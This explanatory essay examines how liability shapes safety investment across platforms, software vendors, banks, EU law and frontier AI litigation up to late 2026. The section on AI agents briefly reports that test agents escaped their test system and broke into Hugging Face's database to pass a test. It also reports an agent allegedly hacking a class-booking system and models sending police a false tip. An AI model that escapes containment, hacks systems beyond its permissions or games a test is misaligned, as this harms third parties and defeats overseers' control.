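A simple example can explain why these changes produced such different responses. Suppose a platform faces $20m a year in expected damages or fines. Careful detection costs $5m and cuts the expected bill to $8m, for a total of $13m. A crude filter that deletes anything doubtful costs $1m, drives away users worth $2m, and also cuts the expected bill to $8m, for a total of $11m.

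If the service earns $50m a year, the platform keeps it running and buys the crude filter. If it earns only $10m, the platform closes it. If users can recover $4m for wrongful removals, the crude filter costs $15m in total and careful detection becomes the better choice. The platform stops looking for harm if the law applies only to platforms that know about it and not looking cuts the bill to $2m.

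Craigslist roughly fits the case of the service that earns too little. Its personal advertisements were free, so it lost little by closing them, just as DuPont lost little when it stopped selling to implant makers. Facebook had tens of millions of users in Germany, which gave it good reason to stay and hire reviewers. Germany also exempted small networks, which were the most likely to leave.

Platforms also improve more easily when the law targets something specific. Snap could remove one filter, and German regulators could check whether Facebook had a working complaint form. FOSTA listed no steps that would have made Craigslist's personal advertisements safe to keep. The copyright safe harbour does list steps for platforms, and no comparable wave of closures followed it, though a platform can meet its conditions without looking for infringing files.

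Safety gains shrink if users can move to a platform the rule does not cover. Sex advertisements moved abroad within months, and teenagers who run out of time on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta's settlement accounts for this by tightening its limits for teenagers if rival platforms accept similar terms. The daily limit would fall from two hours to one, and the night-time block would grow from six hours to nine.

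## Software security: vendors that disclaimed liability and banks that could not

Congress never gave software vendors a shield like the one it gave platforms, but their licences protected them in much the same way, because courts let them disclaim liability for losses from security flaws. Banks faced many of the same criminals, but in some countries the law or the card networks made them pay for fraud, and occasionally shifted those losses to someone else on a fixed date. If the models are right, whoever bears the loss will work hardest to prevent it, and software vendors will leave more repairs until after sale.

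### What a security flaw costs its vendor

A vendor that pays no damages for a security flaw can still lose customers and market value. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, used an event study of about 146 announcements of security flaws in the products of 18 listed companies over roughly five years. On the day of the announcement, the vendor lost an average of 0.63% of its market value, or $0.86bn. The dollar average is large because some of the vendors were enormous. At the same percentage, a company worth $500m would have lost about $3m.

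They write the vendor's cost as

cost to the vendor = cost of the patch + λ × cost to users

where λ is the share of users' losses that comes back to the vendor through lost sales, a damaged reputation or the prospect of future liability. Suppose a flaw costs users $500m and the patch costs $5m. If λ is a fifth, as for the immune firm in the earlier worked example, the flaw costs the vendor $105m. If the vendor had to compensate everyone, it would cost $505m. The fall in share prices suggests that λ is above zero, since patches cost far less than $0.86bn. Telang and Wattal did not measure users' losses, so their results cannot show whether λ is closer to a half or a hundredth.

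Vendors' share prices also fell about 0.8 percentage points more when no patch was ready at the time of the announcement, but it made no significant difference whether the vendor or an outsider had found the flaw. In the version of the study published in 2007, small vendors and those in competitive markets lost more, as one would expect if the penalty comes from customers who can leave. These losses give vendors some reason to write better code, but also a reason to keep a flaw quiet until the patch is ready.

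Shares often move by more than 0.63% on an ordinary day, so the effect can be seen only in an average over many announcements. Flaws that reach national newspapers are probably worse than most, and a price that drops on the day of the announcement may recover within weeks.

### How publicity speeds up patches

Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it and customers can ask why it is still there. In a 2010 article, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied flaws recorded by the website SecurityFocus and by CERT, a US-funded centre that handles flaw reports. They found that, at any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing a patch on any day while the flaw was secret, users would wait 100 days on average, compared with 40 days if the chance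 were 2.5%.

Some of this may be reverse causation, because people who find flaws often delay publication until the vendor is nearly ready to release a patch. The article also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source vendors, whose code anyone can read, patched faster than vendors that keep their code secret. Liability can't explain that second difference, because open-source licences disclaim it at least as thoroughly as commercial ones.

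Security researchers pushed vendors to fix flaws by setting a date on which they would publish them. CERT normally publishes a flaw 45 days after telling the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, adopted a 90-day limit in 2014. By its own count, about 96% of the flaws it had reported by mid-2019 were fixed in time.

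Researchers once disagreed about whether publishing software flaws makes users safer. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls a debate at a 2004 workshop. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued that software contains so many flaws that publishing a few improves it too little to make up for the attacks on people who do not patch promptly. Telang replied that without publicity vendors would not patch at all. The answer depended on how fast software runs out of flaws. A year later Andy Ozment, a student of the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, concluded from bug reports that software does improve with age.

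Vendors save money by catching flaws before release. Telang and Wattal cite estimates that a security fix costs $2,000 to $9,000 during testing and several times that afterwards. But this saving is small compared with what users lose by installing patches. If a million users each spend ten minutes on a patch, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the patch costs them $5m. The vendor might have saved $60,000 by finding the flaw in testing. In Lam's model, a vendor neglects prevention because users bear this cost, even if the vendor pays for all the damage from attacks.

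### Microsoft's security programme

In 2002 Microsoft began spending heavily on prevention, although its licences protected it from almost all claims. Anderson had argued in 2001 that Windows was insecure because of commercial incentives, not careless engineers. Microsoft had won the market by making Windows attractive to the developers who wrote programs for it, and security made their work harder. Buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they did not pay more for security.

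Two worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, changed that in 2001. Telang and Wattal cite an estimate that one of them, Code Red, did $2.1bn of damage. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Code Red and the second worm, Nimda, led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server. The September 11 attacks had also made executives worry about security. After finding an alarming number of flaws in a new product, .NET, Microsoft paused its development to train the staff and look for more.

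In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo that put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then ordered 8,500 engineers to stop writing new code and review what they had. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reports that the review took nearly two months instead of one and made up most of the $100m or more that the company spent on the effort in half a year. Microsoft's revenue was over $7.2bn in one quarter, so this was less than 1% of revenue.

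The emergency review grew into a permanent process. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it worked. A central security team assigned each product an adviser at the planning stage. Designers listed what an attacker might want and how they could reach it, which the team considered the most valuable step. Programmers ran tools that scan code for known kinds of error, and testers fed programs malformed data to see what broke. Two to six months before completion, the central team carried out a final review independently of the product's developers.

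Microsoft counted the "critical" and "important" security bulletins it issued for Windows, and its bulletins for two other products, before and after the change:

| Product | Period compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after its third service pack | 15 months each | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after its third service pack | 21 months each | 7 | 1 |

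Security probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is doubtful. The Windows drop is 78% by bulletins but 63% by Microsoft's published count of first-year vulnerabilities, partly because one bulletin can cover several flaws. The drop may also be partly due to attackers and researchers paying less attention to a system that few customers have installed yet. The other two comparisons follow the same product over time, and if Ozment was right, software gets safer with age anyway. Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to make conclusive claims.

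They also thought that market forces, the need to protect critical infrastructure, and the need to keep people's trust in computing were pushing vendors towards security, and they did not mention liability. A firm immune from liability in the models behaves much like this, because the worms had made customers notice security and the fix was cheap for a company of Microsoft's size.

Pressure of this kind can fade. In 2023 hackers backed by the Chinese government got into the email accounts of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. Fortune (2024) reports that a government review board blamed "a cascade of errors" at Microsoft and called its security culture inadequate. The board found that the company had drifted from its ethos of 2002, according to GeekWire, and that it still didn't know exactly how the hackers had obtained the key they used. Microsoft's security spending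 again followed a public embarrassment and the anger of a large customer. The company announced a new security programme in late 2023 and later tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

None of these episodes can show what liability would have done. Nearly every vendor's licence contained the same disclaimers before and after 2002, so there is no group of similar companies that had to pay for their flaws. Makers of cars and medical devices are liable when their software injures someone, but regulators also inspect those products, and the harm is of a different kind. Under strict liability, Microsoft might have started its programme years earlier, or it might have spent the money on lawyers.

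### Disputed cash withdrawals

When a customer denies making a cash withdrawal, either she or the bank has to bear the loss. Countries have differed on which of them does, so payment fraud allows comparisons that software does not.

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compared how Britain and the United States handled disputed cash withdrawals. In *Judd v. Citibank*, an American judge had refused to accept the bank's claim that its machines could not be wrong, because no customer could disprove it. US rules came to require banks to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks denied that their systems made mistakes, and told customers who complained that they were lying or confused, or that a relative had used the card.

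Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* found that American banks spent less on security than British banks, the opposite of what the models predict. British banks protected customers' PINs with security modules, tamper-resistant computers that keep the secret keys away from the bank's own programmers. Most American banks handled PINs in ordinary software, and by late 1990 only about 300 of at least 1,000 US processing centres had bought the modules. Refunding customers who made false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year, too little to justify an expensive security programme. In cities where fraud was more common, banks installed cameras at cash machines.

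Anderson argued that British banks bought the modules to win disputes with customers. A bank with a module could tell a court that nobody on its staff could have known the PIN. American banks had to refund the money anyway, so they got only the security benefit, and most decided it wasn't worth the price.

Meanwhile, British banks neglected precautions that would have helped. Most frauds Anderson studied came from blunders in running the systems, or from staff who stole cards and PINs. Investigating complaints would have exposed both. John Munden, an English policeman, came back from holiday to find £460 missing and complained to his bank, which had him prosecuted for attempted fraud. It came out at the trial that the bank's technical witness had written the system twenty years earlier. The bank had no security management and had not investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions.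 The court convicted Munden, but an appeal court cleared him in 1996.

The economist Hal Varian later suggested to Anderson that this was moral hazard. The bank staff who handled complaints had no reason to take them seriously, and thieves among their colleagues knew it. In June 1992 the British minister responsible for bank regulation said that errors affected at most two cash-machine transactions in three million. Under pressure from lawsuits, the banks eventually admitted a rate of 1 in 34,000, and Anderson guessed that the true rate was 1 in 10,000. At Anderson's rate, about one in four customers who made weekly withdrawals for fifty years would experience an error.

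The comparison between British and American banks is famous among security researchers, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Anderson advised the customers who were suing the British banks, and he based his count of American security modules on what salesmen told him. Moore writes in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* that British banks suffered higher fraud losses per head, but in 1993 Anderson had called losses "rather hard to quantify" because banks kept no central record of complaints. The comparison does establish that security spending is a poor measure of care, since a bank that bears no liability can buy expensive equipment to avoid becoming liable.

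### The 2015 shift in card fraud

For decades, the bank that issued an American payment card usually bore the loss when a criminal copied its magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. Chip cards are much harder to copy, but they work only if the bank issues the chip and the shop has a terminal that reads it, so neither side gained much by moving alone. In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced that from 1 October 2015 counterfeit losses would fall on whichever side had not adopted the chip (dates from the Kansas City Fed). If both sides had adopted it, or neither had, the issuer would still pay.

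Before the deadline, issuers and retailers were both paying millions for new cards and terminals, according to the Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015). By July 2016, 88% of Mastercard's US consumer credit cards had chips. Shops were slower to switch. Visa counted about 392,000 that accepted chips in September 2015, and 3.7 million by the middle of 2019. Many had good reason to wait. Criminals use copied cards to buy things they can resell, so an electronics shop might lose thousands of dollars a month, while a sandwich shop that expects to lose $50 a year gains little from a $500 terminal. Petrol stations would have had to replace the card readers in their pumps, and the networks postponed the shift for them until 2021.

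Mastercard reported that the cost of counterfeit fraud fell 54% in a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching to chip cards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015*. But criminals can take copied cards to shops that haven't switched, so this figure overstates the national drop.

The best later evidence is less encouraging. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (2025), by Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, covers debit card payments on networks that handle approval and settlement in two separate messages, as Visa's and Mastercard's main networks do. The rate of counterfeit fraud on these payments had not declined. Fraud with lost and stolen cards had increased, and so had total fraud in shops. Issuers' losses fell as a share of payments, while those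 of merchants and cardholders rose. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) had found that merchants were bearing a significantly higher share of fraud, but expected this to ease as more shops bought terminals.

So the rule shifted the losses and got people to buy the equipment, but it did not reduce fraud on these payments. One reason is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes, which criminals could still copy. Another is that most US credit card payments in shops require no PIN, so a thief can use a stolen chip card as easily as its owner. Card issuers would have to lead any move to PINs, but they had less reason to do so because the new rule had just lowered their losses.

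In countries that adopted chip cards earlier, fraud moved to purchases where the chip isn't read. Britain made the change around 2005. By its payment industry's figures, losses from online and telephone purchases rose from about £151m in 2004 to £328m in 2008, while losses from lost and stolen cards halved. Total card fraud rose from £505m to £610m. Anderson described the European change as diverting fraud without stopping it, though online shopping was growing quickly in those years and would have brought more fraud anyway. In the United States, online debit card fraud did not rise significantly right after 2015. Kansas City Fed (2025) suggests that criminals had little need to move online because fraud in shops was still easy.

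### Payments that victims make themselves

Refund rules usually cover payments that the customer did not authorise. They leave out the customer whom a scammer persuades to send the money. Moore sorted the losses that victims reported to the FBI by whether banks and other intermediaries usually pay for that kind of crime:

| Who usually bears the loss | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, card companies and platforms (card fraud, phishing, identity theft, undelivered goods) | $915m | $895m | $628m |
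| Victims (investment scams, fake invoices, romance scams and others) | $6.7bn | $9.9bn | $11.5bn |

Moore argues that intermediaries control fraud well when they have to pay for it, and that criminals turn to victims whom nobody protects. Reported investment losses more than tripled in two years, which fits this argument. Moore also describes falling victim himself when he mistakenly paid a stranger's PayPal request for $789.99. PayPal closed his complaint after 18 minutes because he had authorised the payment. The money stayed in his bank for another day, but nobody at PayPal had told him to call the bank at once.

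Moore's totals show how much of the reported loss falls on victims, but they don't show that liable companies suffer less fraud. People who get their money back from a bank have little reason to report the fraud to the FBI. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, put card fraud in the United States at about $14bn in 2023, some 80 times the card and cheque fraud in the FBI's figures. Phishing is also often the first step in a larger theft that the FBI counts under another heading.

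Britain has since run something closer to a test. Under a voluntary code from 2019, refunds to scam victims varied widely between banks. In 2022 TSB, which had promised to refund all innocent customers, returned over nine-tenths of their losses, while AIB returned about a tenth. Since 7 October 2024 banks and other payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 to customers whom scammers tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Until then the receiving bank had little financial reason to check who was opening an account with it, although it was often best placed to stop the scam.

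Reimbursement rose, and the regulator reported that victims got back 86% of eligible losses in the first three months. Banks had warned that customers would become careless. The rule lets a bank refuse to reimburse someone who was grossly negligent, but banks rejected only about 2% of claims for that reason. Helland and Tabarrok measured whether pilots took less care, but no one has done the same for bank customers.

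The rule's effect on the scams themselves is harder to find. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that losses fell 2% in 2024, to £451m, and the number of cases fell 20%. The rule covered only the last twelve weeks of that year. In the first half of 2025 cases fell again, but losses rose 12% from a year earlier, to £258m. Banks had been adding warnings and delays to suspicious payments since before 2024, partly because they expected the rule, so a clean before-and-after comparison is impossible.

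Some of the losses moved to payments abroad, which the refund rule does not cover and whose share of scam losses rose from 6% to 11% in 2024. About 70% of cases begin online, often with an advertisement or a message on social media, but the platforms contribute nothing to the refunds. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer but cannot take down the advertisement, and Meta's internal limit on action against dubious advertisers shows how a company behaves when others bear the loss.

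### The European rules now arriving

In the United States, the Biden administration proposed in March 2023 that Congress stop software vendors from disclaiming liability by contract and give a safe harbour to those that follow secure development practices. Congress did not act on the proposal. The European Union has passed two laws that together do much of what the administration proposed.

| | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
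|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Compensation for people harmed by a defective product, including software | Security standards for software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| Who enforces it | Victims, in national courts | National regulators |
| When it applies | To products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
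| What a company can lose | Full compensation, with no cap | Fines of up to €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer buys it on a disc, downloads it or uses it over the internet. Makers are strictly liable for defects, and a licence cannot exclude that liability. A program can be defective because it lacks the security that people are entitled to expect, or because its maker failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe. The maker stays liable even if a hacker helped to cause the harm. When a case is technically complicated, a court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

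The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. If a flaw in a home heating controller lets an attacker start a fire, the family can sue the software's maker. But if an attacker uses a flaw in accounting software to shut down a factory for a week, the factory still has only its contract to rely on. Business losses make up most of the cost of insecure software, so the directive leaves vendors' liability for most of that cost unchanged.

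The Cyber Resilience Act reaches further because it applies whether or not anyone is hurt. Manufacturers must assess security risks during design, sell only products without known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. In effect the EU has combined a minimum standard with liability, much as Lam recommended, though it has not tried to set vendors' liability at the fraction of users' losses that Lam's model calls for. Users must still spend time installing the free updates.

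In early December 2026 nobody had yet sued under the directive, because it covers only products sold from 9 December onward. Victims will sue under national laws, which member states must align with the directive by the same date, so its effect will depend partly on how each country does that.

The available evidence concerns the cost of compliance. When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it forecast that companies would spend up to €29bn to comply, or about 2% of the turnover of the products covered, and that the law would cut the cost of security incidents by €180bn to €290bn a year. In a Linux Foundation survey published in 2025, manufacturers expected to raise prices by about 6% on average, though most respondents, many of them open-source developers, knew little or nothing about the Act.

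Compliance spending covers finding flaws, but also documenting precautions a company already took and paying lawyers to check the documents. British banks' security modules show why not all of it should be counted as safety spending. The new reports of exploited flaws may eventually provide a better measure, but their number will probably rise at first regardless of any change in security, because manufacturers previously had no general duty to report them.

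## Lawsuits, bills and company responses in frontier AI up to late 2026

Software licences mainly protect vendors against claims for lost money, but the best-known lawsuits against AI developers concern deaths, where a licence is a much weaker defence. The families' lawyers have borrowed the design-defect argument from lawsuits over cars and social media. By August 2026 OpenAI alone faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Developers have since also been accused of harm caused by AI agents that act on outside computer systems. No federal statute sets out when an AI developer must pay for harm, though members of Congress have drafted several competing rules.

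### Chatbots and self-harm

Character.AI let people chat with AI characters, mostly created by other users. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. Garcia claims that her son had formed an intense romantic attachment to one of the chatbots, according to Wisner Baum, a plaintiffs' law firm. In October 2024 she sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had just returned to Google under a $2.7bn deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

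Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's messages were speech protected by the First Amendment. It did not rely on Section 230, which was a poor fit because the company's own software had written the messages. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the First Amendment argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of a reliable age check, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component.

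UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. It is an early sign, because a trial judge's ruling binds no other court. No jury or appeals court reviewed the ruling, since Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2026), the family says ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", and OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. In its defence, quoted by the think tank AEI, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. The parents can use the same number against the company, since software that detected the danger 100 times could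 have ended the conversation. As in *Larsen*, the question is whether the maker took reasonable care to limit an injury it could foresee.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Adams was a third party, like the couple beside the parked car in the Autopilot case.

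States have also sued. Kentucky filed a case against Character Technologies in January 2026, with help from a law firm that played a leading part in the opioid and social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Pennsylvania sued in May over chatbots that posed as doctors, one of which gave a fake licence number. In November a North Carolina couple's case against Google reached a federal court in California. The couple allege that Google negligently put a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on school laptops, and that the chatbot coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

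### What the chatbot companies changed

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces better detection of self-harm and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate, more restricted model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued days earlier |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines had sued a month earlier, and Adam's father had testified in the Senate |
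| October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 | More families had sued, a federal inquiry had begun, and senators had just proposed a ban |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts to estimate users' ages and restrict accounts that seem to belong to minors | Seven suits had followed in November |

These changes followed the lawsuits much more quickly than most changes on social media did. But a company can't build a separate model for teenagers in a few days, so the work had probably begun before the Texas families sued. Lawsuits may have sped up the release, as verdicts sped up some changes to cars in Graham's case studies. The companies may also have been expecting to be sued. OpenAI had trained its models to handle conversations about suicide long before the Raines sued, although the Raines allege that it relaxed its rules in the year before Adam died.

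Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is the change most likely to have been a response to liability. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, who said that in 30 years of litigation no other company had taken responsibility in this way, though he had an interest in showing that the lawsuits worked. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) gives equal weight to pressure from regulators. By the company's own account, minors were less than a tenth of its users, so the ban cost little compared with the cases it might prevent. Like Craigslist when it dropped personal advertisements, the company gave up a small part of its business.

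Character Technologies, which had been worth more than $1bn in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It owed more than $50m, and Disney opened the bidding for its assets at $20m, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high development costs in its filing, but it also mentioned legal and regulatory difficulties in its public statement, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Anyone who still has a claim against the company must share the sale proceeds with its other creditors.

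### How courts and jurors handle AI claims

Deaths linked to chatbots dominate the news but are a small part of AI litigation. For *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu, Hutson and their colleagues searched for US federal court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They found 727 and kept the 559 in which AI mattered to the dispute. The number of such opinions had more than doubled since 2023. The researchers sorted 469 of the cases by topic.

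| Topic | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 28.8% |
| AI used in legal proceedings | 27.1% |
| Consumer protection | 18.3% |
| Data protection | 9.2% |
| Harmful conduct | 8.1% |
| Discrimination and bias | 4.7% |
| Competition between companies | 3.8% |

About 38 cases involve harmful conduct, which covers negligence and intentional harm. Judges mostly applied existing law, so the cases they heard concerned harms that an older statute or doctrine already covered. Yu and Hutson found that those cases poorly matched the harms recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures.

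The count understates injury claims because it leaves out state courts, where the Raines filed their case, and cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. A language model did most of the sorting, though it agreed closely with human reviewers on a sample of 50 cases. Even so, most companies that use AI have had more reason to worry about copyright than injury.

When an injury case does reach a jury, some jurors may want to blame the software itself. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages, so the jury has to divide the fault among people and companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how mock jurors reassign the blame they place on an AI. Each of 199 Americans judged two of four invented cases. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice from videos she had posted online and faked her kidnapping, and her husband responded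 without checking. The mock jurors divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

In the first round, 36% of the mock jurors put some blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, part of it went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues counted. Because the range is wide, the study is better evidence that this shift happens than of how common it is.

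A small shift in fault can cost the victim a lot. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the company, 20% to the user, 10% to the victim and 30% to the AI. If the AI's share moves to the company, the victim can claim $90,000. If it moves to the victim, she can claim only $60,000, and another ten points would leave her with nothing in a state that bars claims by victims who bear half the fault or more. If it moves to the user, who may be a criminal with no money, she may never collect that share.

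Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that any company or user that was careless with generative AI should be liable for the whole award, as under the joint liability rule that Carvell and colleagues studied. Nguyen's team had worried that jurors might change their findings to help or block such an award. Few mock jurors changed their answers enough to alter the result when they learned how the legal rules would convert percentages into money. However, the participants read short descriptions online by themselves, while real jurors hear lawyers argue about the evidence and must reach a verdict together.

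### Harm done by AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending messages or logging in to websites. In one Australian case, a user asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents it was testing escaped from the test system and broke into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to pass the test.

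ARI (2025), a policy group, argues that agents pose risks that older software did not, because they make their own decisions in situations nobody planned for. This makes it hard to apply laws written for human wrongdoers. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and perhaps neither the man who wanted a place in the class nor the company that built the agent intended any hacking. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg article, quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

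Negligence law covers part of this gap because it doesn't require intent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that it can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as he believes it has in computer security. He thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability without new legislation if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, a standard the industry is still working out. The economic loss rule might also bar claims from businesses that lost only money. Weil's warning is most convincing where the user made an innocent request and the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

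Proving carelessness may be easier than it sounds. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining the software. A court might draw the same inference if an AI agent breaks into a stranger's database.

The courts also have to decide which company was at fault. One company may train a model, another may host it, a third may adapt it into an agent, and a customer may give the agent its task. Lior thinks the developer is often best placed to bear most of the responsibility, with a share for companies whose own choices added to the harm. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions adopts a version of this approach for discrimination cases, making developers and deployers liable according to their relative fault. Elsewhere, contracts between the companies may determine who is liable.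 The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that developers use these contracts to pass liability to small firms that cannot test or repair the underlying model.

So far governments have mostly asked for information. More than a dozen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. No victim had sued and the harm was small, so embarrassment or concern about safety explains the decision at least as well as fear of damages.

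### The federal and state proposals

The Trump administration has argued for relying on lawsuits instead of new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In a television interview that month, he imagined an AI lab warning of a 10% chance of human extinction and then asking the government to remove its liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He refused to grant any such exemption and said the labs "can slow down any time they want to". He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

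Bessent accused the companies of seeking a "liability shield", but Anthropic had asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down together. If two laboratories agreed to delay their next models by six months, a customer or the government might sue them for limiting competition. A waiver would block that lawsuit, but a hospital whose records an Anthropic agent had destroyed could still sue Anthropic. The draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave to lawmakers in October dealt with the government's power to act against dangerous models, which it would limit to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

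Bessent's description fits a bill in the Illinois Senate that OpenAI supported in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed. It covered models that cost more than $100m to train. If such a model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1bn in property damage, its developer would be liable only if the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. To keep this protection, the developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports, so the bill offered a safe harbour that depended mainly on disclosure. OpenAI presented the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available, and a step towards consistent national rules.

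Most of the federal proposals would increase liability:

| Proposal | When a developer would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley) | Its system was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | It failed in a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' bill | It failed in a duty of care | Draft, September 2026 |
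| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy) | It failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities | Announced by October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan) | Its agent caused harm, even if it had taken reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. In Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley argues that parents can sue when a defective toy car hurts a child and should be able to do the same with AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from one. This is the same reasoning as Lior's red light. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill relies on the threat of liability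 to make developers find precautions themselves, and prescribes none in particular. A company that deploys someone else's system would become liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

The two agent bills differ in whether reasonable care would protect a developer. Suppose an agent breaks into a clinic's computers while carrying out an ordinary request, and the clinic loses $2m. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the clinic would have to show that the developer had not set reasonable limits on the agent's ability to hack, which is close to negligence. Under Trahan's draft, the clinic could recover even if the limits had been reasonable, which is strict liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, notes that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would include the clinic because it never chose to use the agent.

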